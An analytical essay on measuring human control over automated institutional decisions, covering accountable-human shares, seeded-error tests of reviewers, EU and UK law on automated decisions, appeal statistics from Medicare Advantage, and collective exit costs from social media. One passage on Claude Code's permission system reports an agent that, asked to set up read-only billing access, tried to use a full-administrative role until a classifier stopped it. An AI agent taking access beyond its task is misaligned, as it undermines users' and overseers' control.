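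Mutual information can also be calculated without a grid, given something that varies and a record of what follows. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial, the agent's leaning was chosen at random with equal odds, and participants followed it 86% of the time. If they followed both leanings equally often, the leaning carried about 0.42 bits of information about each analytical choice, out of a possible 1. A public agency could run a similar test on its caseworkers by varying what the software recommends in cases where either answer is defensible. The result would show how much the software influences caseworkers' decisions, but not whether the public has any say over the software.

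## How many decisions still have an accountable human?

The first practical indicator is the share of decisions with an accountable human. It measures who actually decides, because a count of votes misses AI systems that only advise. The rest of society influences an institution largely through people who can change its decisions and have to answer for them. A minister can instruct an official, a court can question one, and voters can remove the minister. If the share falls, people have fewer points at which to intervene.

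### Building the count

Anyone calculating the share must first choose what counts as one decision. A benefits office may run hundreds of calculations before it makes one payment, and counting each of them would make almost any office look automated. Counting signatures would make an office look less automated than it is, since an official can sign a batch of 1,000 letters at once. The most useful unit is probably an outcome for a person, such as the office granting, refusing or stopping a claim. The rule that sets who qualifies is also a decision, and it needs a separate entry because it settles thousands of cases.

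The next step is to sort the cases by how the office reached them:

- In a fully automated decision, the outcome takes effect without any person considering the case.
- In an approved decision, the machine proposes an outcome and a person accepts or rejects it.
- In an advised decision, a person works out the outcome with a machine's score or recommendation to hand.

The last two are easy to confuse in practice. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the official had to record reasons before seeing the machine's answer or could simply click "accept".

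The cases also need weights. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Of these, 8,000 are small, worth £250 each, and 2,000 are large, worth £4,000 each, so that £10 million is at stake in total. People take part in half of each kind. The office then considers two ways of reorganising:

| | Small decisions with a person | Large decisions with a person | Share by number | Share by money at stake |
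|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Move staff to large cases | 1,000 | 1,800 | 28% | 74.5% |
| Move staff to small cases | 7,000 | 400 | 74% | 33.5% |

Under the first plan, human involvement appears to fall if the office counts cases and to rise if it counts money. Under the second plan, the reverse is true. An office that published only the share of cases could therefore report more human involvement while it automated most of the decisions that matter.

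Money is a crude measure of stakes, because losing £250 can be a disaster for one family and a nuisance for another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, offers two other candidates, criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). An office can make good a wrongly delayed payment later, but it may not be able to undo an eviction that results. Any set of weights involves a moral judgement, so an office should choose its weights before it sees the results and publish the unweighted counts as well.

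### Is the person really deciding?

A name on a file may be very weak evidence that a person was accountable for the decision. Rubber-stamping means approving something when you would have approved whatever the machine proposed, and it looks the same as real approval in the records. Four tests can help tell them apart.

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that people reject or change. A low rate is ambiguous, because the machine may be right or the reviewer may be passive. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 proposals and reject 20, an override rate of 2%. In the first office, the machine made 20 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, it made 200 and the reviewers missed 180.

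Time per case can show that a real review was impossible, but not that one took place. An official who clears 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, which might be enough to check a date of birth but not a disputed medical history. Tomašev and colleagues discuss a related measure, span of control, which is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. For AI agents, it is the number one person can oversee without getting too tired or missing too many errors.

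Authority is harder to measure. An official may be formally allowed to reject the machine's recommendation, but have to write a justification and find a supervisor each time, while accepting it takes one click. An auditor can compare how much work it takes to agree and to disagree, and find out what happened to the officials who disagreed most often.

The most informative test is to slip seeded errors into the queue, which are cases that a reviewer ought to reject, and see how many get through. (The office has to remove them before they affect anyone.) *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, recommends this as a way to expose rubber-stamping. In the example above, reviewers in the first office would catch nearly all the seeded errors and those in the second about 10%. The queue should also contain sound cases whose correct answer is known, because a reviewer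 who rejected everything would catch every error. Together the two kinds of planted case give an estimate of how often the machine is wrong:

machine's error rate = (override rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the catch rate is the share of bad proposals that reviewers reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound proposals they reject. For the second office, with no false alarms, this gives 2% ÷ 10%, or 20%, which matches its 200 mistakes.

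The estimate holds only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A commenter on the post adds that this kind of test favours failures that the testers expect, and ignores the institution's incentives. Reviewers may see an error and stay silent because they fear liability, or report it and nobody acts for months.

### What experiments on human review have found

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

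The second experiment did find a different bias. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, on civil servants, did not find this bias. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination.

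These results are only partly reassuring, because people who defer equally to algorithms and experts may still be deferring too much. The participants were also judging hypothetical cases in a survey, whereas a caseworker may see similar screens all day.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, creating an accidental seeded-error test on real cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. These workers had other information about each family to check the score against.

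*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) is much more pessimistic. Green compared 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Most of that research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green concludes that the policies create a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools.

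However, some of Green's evidence concerns bad human decisions rather than absent ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Those judges may have made things worse, but they clearly had the power to decide and used it. The indicator would rightly count their cases as having a human decision-maker, so a high share would not show that the decisions were good.

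Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a much larger seeded-error test. It used Claude Code, the AI company's agent for writing software and running commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before running many of these commands. An outside firm had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring.

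The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Repetition seems to have been part of the problem, since testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

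Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. People protecting their own files might be more careful. But someone who reviews other people's benefit claims all day may have no more at stake than the testers did, and the same decline over a session could occur in any office with a long queue.

### How often people let AI agents act alone

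In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the 3% they reject must be rejected for reasons other than danger, such as a user changing their mind. If every rejection were a caught dangerous command, the 13.6% catch rate would imply that over a fifth of the commands were dangerous, which is absurd. The formula above therefore needs a false-alarm rate.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They are evidently able to object, and they do so more often when deciding what to do than when reviewing one command among hundreds. The share of decisions that a person approved therefore depends heavily on whether we count plans or steps. If a user approves a plan and the agent then takes 200 steps unsupervised, that share is 100% when counting plans and 0% when counting steps.

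But counting only plans would miss a lot. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before the classifier stopped it. Someone who approved the request as worded would not have known about the role.

Many users had stopped approving each step before the company changed anything. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that automatic approval was more common among experienced users. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with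 at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study. Part of the increase may occur because people who dislike delegating are more likely to stop using the tool.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Someone who does this well has some control, but a count of approvals would miss them.

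On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in late October it began extending this default to most of its other apps. For anyone who kept the default, the share of steps that a person approves must have dropped sharply, while the share of dangerous commands stopped probably rose. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. No person would have reviewed those commands before they ran.

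### Where the law draws the line

The legal definition of an automated decision affects the count by determining which decisions an organisation has to record, explain or justify. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions including explicit consent. Taken literally, "solely" means that any human involvement puts a decision outside the rule. Green notes that this gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, and that 20 of the 41 policies restrict only decisions that are solely automated. European regulators have tried to close this loophole by insisting that the human involvement be meaningful. Green found that seven policies use this stricter standard, but none defines it precisely.

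The EU's Court of Justice widened the definition of an automated decision in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender issues the refusal.

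The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The Act also allows many more such decisions if the organisation tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The change could lead to more automation, but it could also make the British figures more accurate, since an organisation that may lawfully automate has less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a case.

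Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation takes certain harmful decisions about them "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system", even if a person made the final decision.

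The two articles now have different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

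Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the regulation did not postpone it. But the regulation did postpone the section of the Act that defines "high-risk", so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by the postponed date are also exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this a structural gap in the law.

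To apply these definitions to the benefits office before any reorganisation, suppose that 5,000 of its decisions are fully automated, 3,000 are approved and 2,000 are advised. Officials spend a few seconds on each of 2,400 approvals and reject none of them. In 1,500 of the advised cases, they almost always follow a fraud score from an outside supplier.

| Which decisions the rule covers | Number covered | Share left over |
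|---|---|---|
| No person involved (Article 22, taken literally) | 5,000 | 50% |
| No meaningful involvement (regulators' reading, and UK law since 2025) | 7,400 | 26% |
| Also those that draw strongly on a score (after SCHUFA) | 8,900 | 11% |
| Any based on a high-risk system's output (Article 86) | 10,000 | 0% |

The office is the same in every row. A government could therefore raise or lower its reported share of human decisions by amending a definition, and figures from two countries may not be comparable. The 11% figure is probably the most useful for tracking control over time, because it excludes cases in which a person was present but the machine's output had in effect determined the outcome. Article 86 is too broad for this purpose because it includes decisions by officials who weigh a machine's advice and often reject it.

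### Blame without power

An accountable human needs both the power to change a decision and the duty to answer for it, and institutions can separate the two. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but the human version protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised because automation usually did it. Public accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

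Counting names would include people in this position as evidence of human control, since the tester who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time and the clerk with 63 seconds per case are both named in the record. Green argues that oversight rules encourage this arrangement by letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line staff. An auditor could check for it by comparing who is disciplined after an error with who could have prevented it. If clerks are disciplined for errors they had neither the time nor the authority to correct, their cases should not count towards the share of decisions with an accountable human.

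Green proposes moving the main check from individual cases to the choice of system. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works, and then obtain public review and approval. Named people would be accountable for the decision to use the system, which affects far more outcomes than a decision in any one case, but the share of individual cases with an accountable human would not rise. The evidence would also need to be renewed, because a reviewer who catches most errors in a trial may catch few after a year of routine approvals.

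## Can the people affected get a decision changed?

An institution's own reviewers miss many errors, but the people harmed by those errors have a reason to look for them. Contestability, the second practical indicator, covers challenges to a single decision, such as a refused loan (case-level challenges), and challenges to the rule behind all such decisions (rule-level challenges). Most published figures are for case-level challenges, although collective control depends mainly on whether people can still challenge the rules.

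### What counts as contesting a decision?

Some definitions of contestability are much broader than others. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) limits it to giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that users and third parties should at least be able to "effectively seek human intervention" in an automated decision (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), want people to be able to intervene throughout a system's life, including while developers are still choosing the data and the model. Kaminski and Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue for an individual legal right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems.

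Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who seeks recourse accepts that the bank was right to refuse a loan and asks what to change, such as paying off a debt. Someone who contests the refusal argues that they would have repaid the loan as things stood. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

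- The file contains a wrong fact, and correcting it would change the outcome.
- The decision-maker overlooked a fact that would overturn the outcome.
- Other models, just as well supported, give a different answer for this person.

Their approach is a sensible way to win a case, but it leaves the rule behind the decision to whoever set it. Suppose a school accuses a student of cheating whenever the probability is above 90%. A thousand students each have a 95% probability, given everything the school has measured, so the school accuses all of them, and about 50 are innocent. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, those 50 accusations are "epistemically correct", because they fit the school's evidence and the risk it accepts, but "normatively incorrect", because the students did not cheat. An innocent student can win only by bringing new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set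 aside the question of whether 90% is too low a threshold. They rely on the decision-maker's own principles because people settle most such disputes by negotiation, not in court.

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) includes both levels in its definition and proposes a score from 0 to 1. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to challenge, traceability, and safeguards against harm or retaliation have weights of 0.12 each. Auditing and adaptivity (whether the system changes in response to challenges) have weights of 0.10 each. Ease of making a challenge and quality of explanations have weights of 0.07 each.

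Their main example, an AI system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, scores 0.551 even though patients cannot start a challenge and have no formal appeal. A system that perfectly explained and logged every decision would still score 0.49 if nobody could challenge it. The score adds up separate properties, so good explanations can make up for a missing appeals process, even though a real appeal fails if any stage is missing.

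### Where appeals stop

An appeal that fully deals with an error goes through six stages:

1. The person learns that the institution has made a decision about them.
2. They understand the reason well enough to see what is wrong with it.
3. They file an appeal.
4. Someone independent of the first decision reviews the case.
5. The reviewer reverses the decision.
6. The institution repairs the rule that caused the error.

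The second stage requires a justification for the decision as well as a description of what happened. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) distinguishes explaining an outcome from justifying it. "Your score was 540" explains a refusal, but an applicant who wants to contest it needs to know why 540 is a good reason to refuse. The third stage stops many people who know they have lost something. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of social media users in which 245 chose not to appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no response.

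People drop out at each stage between a wrong decision and its correction, and these losses multiply. If an institution makes 1,000,000 decisions and 5% are wrong, it makes 50,000 errors. If 2% of the people wronged appeal and 60% of them win, the institution corrects 600 errors and leaves 49,400, or 98.8%, in place. A 2% appeal rate need not mean that people are apathetic. It also results if half of those wronged learn of the decision, 40% of these understand what is wrong with it, and 10% of these file.

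Perfect reviewers would correct only 400 more errors, because just 1,000 of the people wronged reach them. Doubling the share who appeal would correct 600 more. The sixth stage could matter far more than either. If one faulty formula caused 30,000 of the errors, fixing it would prevent fifty times as many errors next year as appeals corrected this year.

### What a high reversal rate means

Medicare Advantage shows how hard it is to interpret appeal figures. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. These insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, so they can gain by refusing care. They require patients to get approval before receiving many expensive treatments, which is known as prior authorisation.

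Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, leaving about 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, which is about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all denials.

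An 80.7% reversal rate could mean that the appeals process is fair and corrects mistakes. It could also mean that the first decisions are bad, or that mainly people with strong cases appeal. KFF adds that some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

Suppose two insurers each deny 10,000 requests, receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 800. At the first, only 800 denials were wrong, and all 800 patients appealed and won. At the second, 8,000 were wrong and the appealed denials were typical of the whole group, so 7,200 wrong denials still stand. The appeal records are identical, but an auditor who checked 200 random unappealed denials at each insurer would find no errors at the first and about 160 at the second.

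The US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) is an audit of this kind. Experts reviewed a random sample of denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. An estimated 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed about 3 in every 13 of these denials within three months, mostly after appeals, so about three-quarters of the apparent mistakes still stood.

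The 13% is far below the reversal rate on appeal, which was already over 80% in 2019. This suggests that appeals were highly selective, although some of the gap may come from documents that patients or doctors added later. In the sample, insurers reversed every appealed denial of a request that met the coverage rules. But the sample began with only 250 denials of prior authorisation, so the 3% is a handful of cases.

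A reversal rate can be misleading by itself, as the figures below for care after a hospital stay show. The first three columns come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
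|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as other appeals, but people appealed those denials less often, so similar shares of denials were reversed. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the HHS Office of Inspector General treats the 95% success rate as a sign that insurers refused some patients necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed.

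Insurers may also overturn their own denials to avoid an independent review. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its denial must send the case to an outside reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares Medicare Advantage with two other markets that have no automatic outside review. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which mainly serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage may therefore partly result from the automatic outside review.

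The same insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) Medicare Advantage requests in 2025. This figure covers only large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not show a rise from the earlier 7.7%. Insurers also do not have to include the number of appeals in these new public reports, so one that reports a 0% success rate for appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

### Winning the case but not changing the rule

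The board chair of a US nursing home association said he had helped residents of his own chain appeal to continue their stays up to 12 times, "winning every time", according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026). This anecdote comes from an industry that wants insurers to pay, but it illustrates how a person can win every individual appeal and still face the same kind of denial again.

The 2022 audit found specific rules behind some of the denials. One insurer refused a patient an MRI of an injured hand because the patient had not first had an X-ray, which Medicare does not require. Another refused a walker to a 76-year-old at risk of falling because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The first insurer reversed its decision on appeal, but unless it also dropped the X-ray requirement, the next patient without an X-ray would have to appeal too.

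Everyone can gain an easier way to challenge decisions in their own cases while losing any way to challenge the rules. As with the Ithaca railway, individual choices do not add up to a say over the system. For example, a benefits office might add a button for instant appeals and pay nearly everyone who presses it. The same office might stop consulting the public about its rules, buy its scoring formula from a supplier that keeps it secret, and settle any case that might reach a court. Each claimant would have a better chance of getting their own money, but no court would ever rule on the formula, and people who do not appeal would still lose out.

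For this reason, *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Four measures could help show whether people can challenge rules in practice:

- **Rules changed after complaints.** An institution would record the cause of every reversal, then report how many recurring faults it had repaired and whether it had reopened past cases. In the example above, if the faulty formula accounted for 360 of the 600 successful appeals, another 29,640 people would still be owed a correction.
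- **Group actions admitted.** This is the share of group claims that a court or regulator considers on their merits. It needs the total number filed as well, because a court that admits both of the two claims it receives may have discouraged a hundred others.
- **Consultations that altered an outcome.** A researcher would compare the draft rule with the final one and trace changes to particular submissions. Corrected spelling should not count, and neither should a concession on something the institution never intended to keep.
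- **Time from first warning to correction.** The clock should start when someone first documents the fault, even if the institution denies it. The measure must include unresolved warnings, or an institution that fixes two faults in six months and ignores a third for ten years would report an average of six months.

None of these should be as high as possible, since some complaints are wrong and some group claims deserve to fail. A fairer test is how often an institution acts on faults that an independent body has confirmed. These events are also rare, so a single year's figures are weak evidence.

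Medicare Advantage gives a rough idea of the fourth measure. In September 2018, the HHS Office of Inspector General warned about inappropriate denials after finding that insurers had overturned about 75% of the denials that people appealed in 2014–2016. Four years and nine months later, in June 2023, a federal rule took effect that required insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, but only for coverage from 2024. The audits may not have caused the change. The problem also continued after the rule, since the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities is from June 2024.

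### When AI writes the appeals

AI could make appeals much easier. A chatbot can explain a refusal, find the relevant rule and draft a letter in minutes. This would help most with the second and third stages. If the share of wronged people who appeal rose from 2% to 40% and they still won 60% of the time, the institution in the earlier example would correct 12,000 errors instead of 600.

However, this assumes that the institution can review all the appeals. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that public offices have relied on the effort of writing an appeal or comment to keep submissions manageable. Once AI removes that effort, each person has a reason to submit more, and the queue slows for everyone. Offices may respond by demanding complicated forms or charging for faster treatment, which would favour people with more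 resources. They could also use AI to sort the appeals, but sorting errors would then determine who gets a hearing.

Suppose the institution's staff can review 2,000 appeals a year, and at first they receive 1,000 from people it has wronged and 1,000 from people it has treated correctly. With AI to help people appeal, 20,000 wronged people do so, as do 19,000 (2%) of the 950,000 people treated correctly. If the staff choose 2,000 of these 39,000 appeals at random, they will correct about 615 errors, hardly more than before. If AI reviews the other 37,000, those appeals become fully automated decisions.

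Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not measure how many appeals AI has generated. Their main example of a flood, in which activists overwhelmed US election offices with records requests after the 2020 election, did not depend on AI. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.7% of denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, so there was no sign of a flood by then. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the share could have risen.

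A flood of appeals would also be easier to handle if the institution could correct faulty rules. The faulty formula caused 60% of the errors, so about 12,000 of the 20,000 justified appeals would concern it. The institution could settle those appeals together by correcting the formula. It could then reopen the cases of the other 18,000 people it had wronged, without waiting for them to appeal.

Public consultations face a similar problem, because a large number of well-written comments no longer shows that many people care. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest panels of randomly selected citizens, and platforms where people vote on short statements instead of submitting text. Both would still need a way to check that each participant is a real person.

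## What does it cost to leave a system or take it back?

People who cannot get a rule changed can sometimes leave the institution that made it. Their exit cost, the third practical indicator, is what they give up by leaving. An institution can treat people worse before they leave if their exit cost is high, but a low exit cost does not guarantee them any say over the institution.

### Exit and voice

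In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers or members can respond when a company, an association or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. Exit is easy to do alone, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong, not what. Through voice, members can explain their reasons, but this takes time and usually works only if other people join in.

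Exit pushes an institution to improve if losing people hurts it, as losing customers hurts a bakery. Hirschman gives the example of a declining public school, which may not be hurt when families leave. The parents who care most about quality and can afford a private school take their children out. The school loses the people most likely to complain effectively, while taxes still fund it. Each family that left was glad to have the option, but the remaining families have less chance of getting the school improved.

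Some institutions may encourage their critics to leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer a way out to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable". He noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

Exit can also strengthen voice. In 1989, the growing number of people leaving East Germany helped prompt those who wanted to stay to protest, as Hirschman acknowledged in 1993. In 2017, the political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder published a formal model in which a government listens only to citizens who could leave and whose departure would hurt it. One of their examples is Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to ask, because it could have moved its money abroad.

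However, their model assumes that groups have already organised, and having no way out is one reason people organise. Protests have often followed a rise in the price of petrol, for example, because drivers can't easily do without it. Exit cost therefore has no single best level. A high exit cost is most worrying where appeals and votes achieve little, and a falling one can be bad if the people who leave would have pushed for reform. Anyone tracking departures should record who left and why, as well as how many.

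### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person who leaves a system can lose money (on a cancellation fee or a new device), time spent learning a replacement, contacts, and data such as photographs or years of customer reviews. Of these, only the loss of contacts depends on what other people do. Suppose a hundred friends use the same messaging app, and each would lose the equivalent of £50 by leaving alone. Their individual losses add up to £5,000. But if all hundred moved to an equally good app on the same day, each might lose only half an hour. This is the reverse of Cohen's locked room, because the friends could all leave together but none of them can easily go first.

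Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both kinds of cost for TikTok and Instagram by surveying American undergraduates in the summer of 2023. After they removed inattentive respondents and those who twice said they did not stand by their answers, the TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and the Instagram sample had 235 users and 25 non-users. As a comparison, another 272 students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps.

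Users valued four weeks without their account in three situations:

- They leave alone while everyone else carries on.
- They leave after the researchers have offered every other participating student at their university money to leave too.
- One decision switches off the accounts of all participating students, including their own.

For the first two, the researchers asked each student whether they would give up the account for a stated sum, then raised or lowered the sum until they had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. They said that a computer would draw a payment at random, and that a selected student would receive the full payment if their price was below it and nothing if their price was above it. Students had a reason to be honest, because naming a higher price could not increase the payment and might lose it.

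For the joint decision, students first chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying, with no money involved. Those who wanted everyone to leave then said whether they would still choose this if they could instead get, say, $60 for everyone staying. The most they would turn down shows how much they would pay for everyone to leave. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to accept the outcome, so nobody needed to worry about imposing a loss on them.

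| Users' answers | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed once others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the platform at their university | 60% | 46% |
| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

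The average user wanted to be paid to quit if others stayed, but would have paid for everyone to quit. Non-users would have paid even more for this, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Among users and non-users, 57% would prefer a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram.

The gap between the two valuations measures how much other people's use hurts somebody who stays off the platform. To see this, set a student's well-being in a world without the platform at zero. Call their well-being as a user U, and their well-being as the only person who has left N:

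cost of leaving alone = U − N

cost of everyone leaving = U − 0

gap between the two costs = −N

For the average TikTok user, U is −$24 and the cost of leaving alone is $55, so N is −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, the student is $24 worse off using it but would be $79 worse off as the only one without it, so the student stays. For Instagram, the gap is $53. A survey that measured only the cost of leaving alone would have recorded both platforms as a large benefit to their users.

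A gap does not by itself prove that anyone is trapped. Someone might want $300 to give up their phone alone and $200 to give it up if everyone else did too. The gap is $100, but that person would still rather live in a world with phones. Bursztyn and colleagues count a person as trapped only if they choose to use the product and would also be better off if nobody did. The navigation apps also had a gap, but students valued their existence, and only 5% would prefer a world without them. Some of the gap may therefore come from dislike of large technology companies, or of other people staring at their phones.

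Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished did not exist. Among these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned it. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, which would make leaving hard even if all their friends left too.

The most direct evidence on collective control is the payment users needed to leave once others had been asked to leave too. The researchers told students to expect 90% of participants in a mass deactivation to comply, yet the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave. A voluntary pledge would therefore be fragile, because many people would gain by going back while the others stayed away. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that helping users coordinate might not be enough. After agreeing to leave, a group would also need a way to keep its members from returning.

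The amounts are much less certain than the contrast between them. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Students on summer break may also need social media more than during term, and older people may not feel the same pressure.

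The mass deactivation never happened either, because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study had estimated, on average, a 45% chance of reaching that target. The two measures of preference also give different results for which platform users would rather be without, perhaps because four weeks without TikTok at one university is very different from a world without it.

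Another experiment suggests that alternatives to a platform become more attractive when everyone leaves it together. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, days before a US ban was due. They asked how much each user would need to be paid to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat if that user alone had left TikTok, and how much if a ban had removed it for everyone. The share who valued the other app more under the ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points for Instagram and about 16 each for YouTube and Snapchat.

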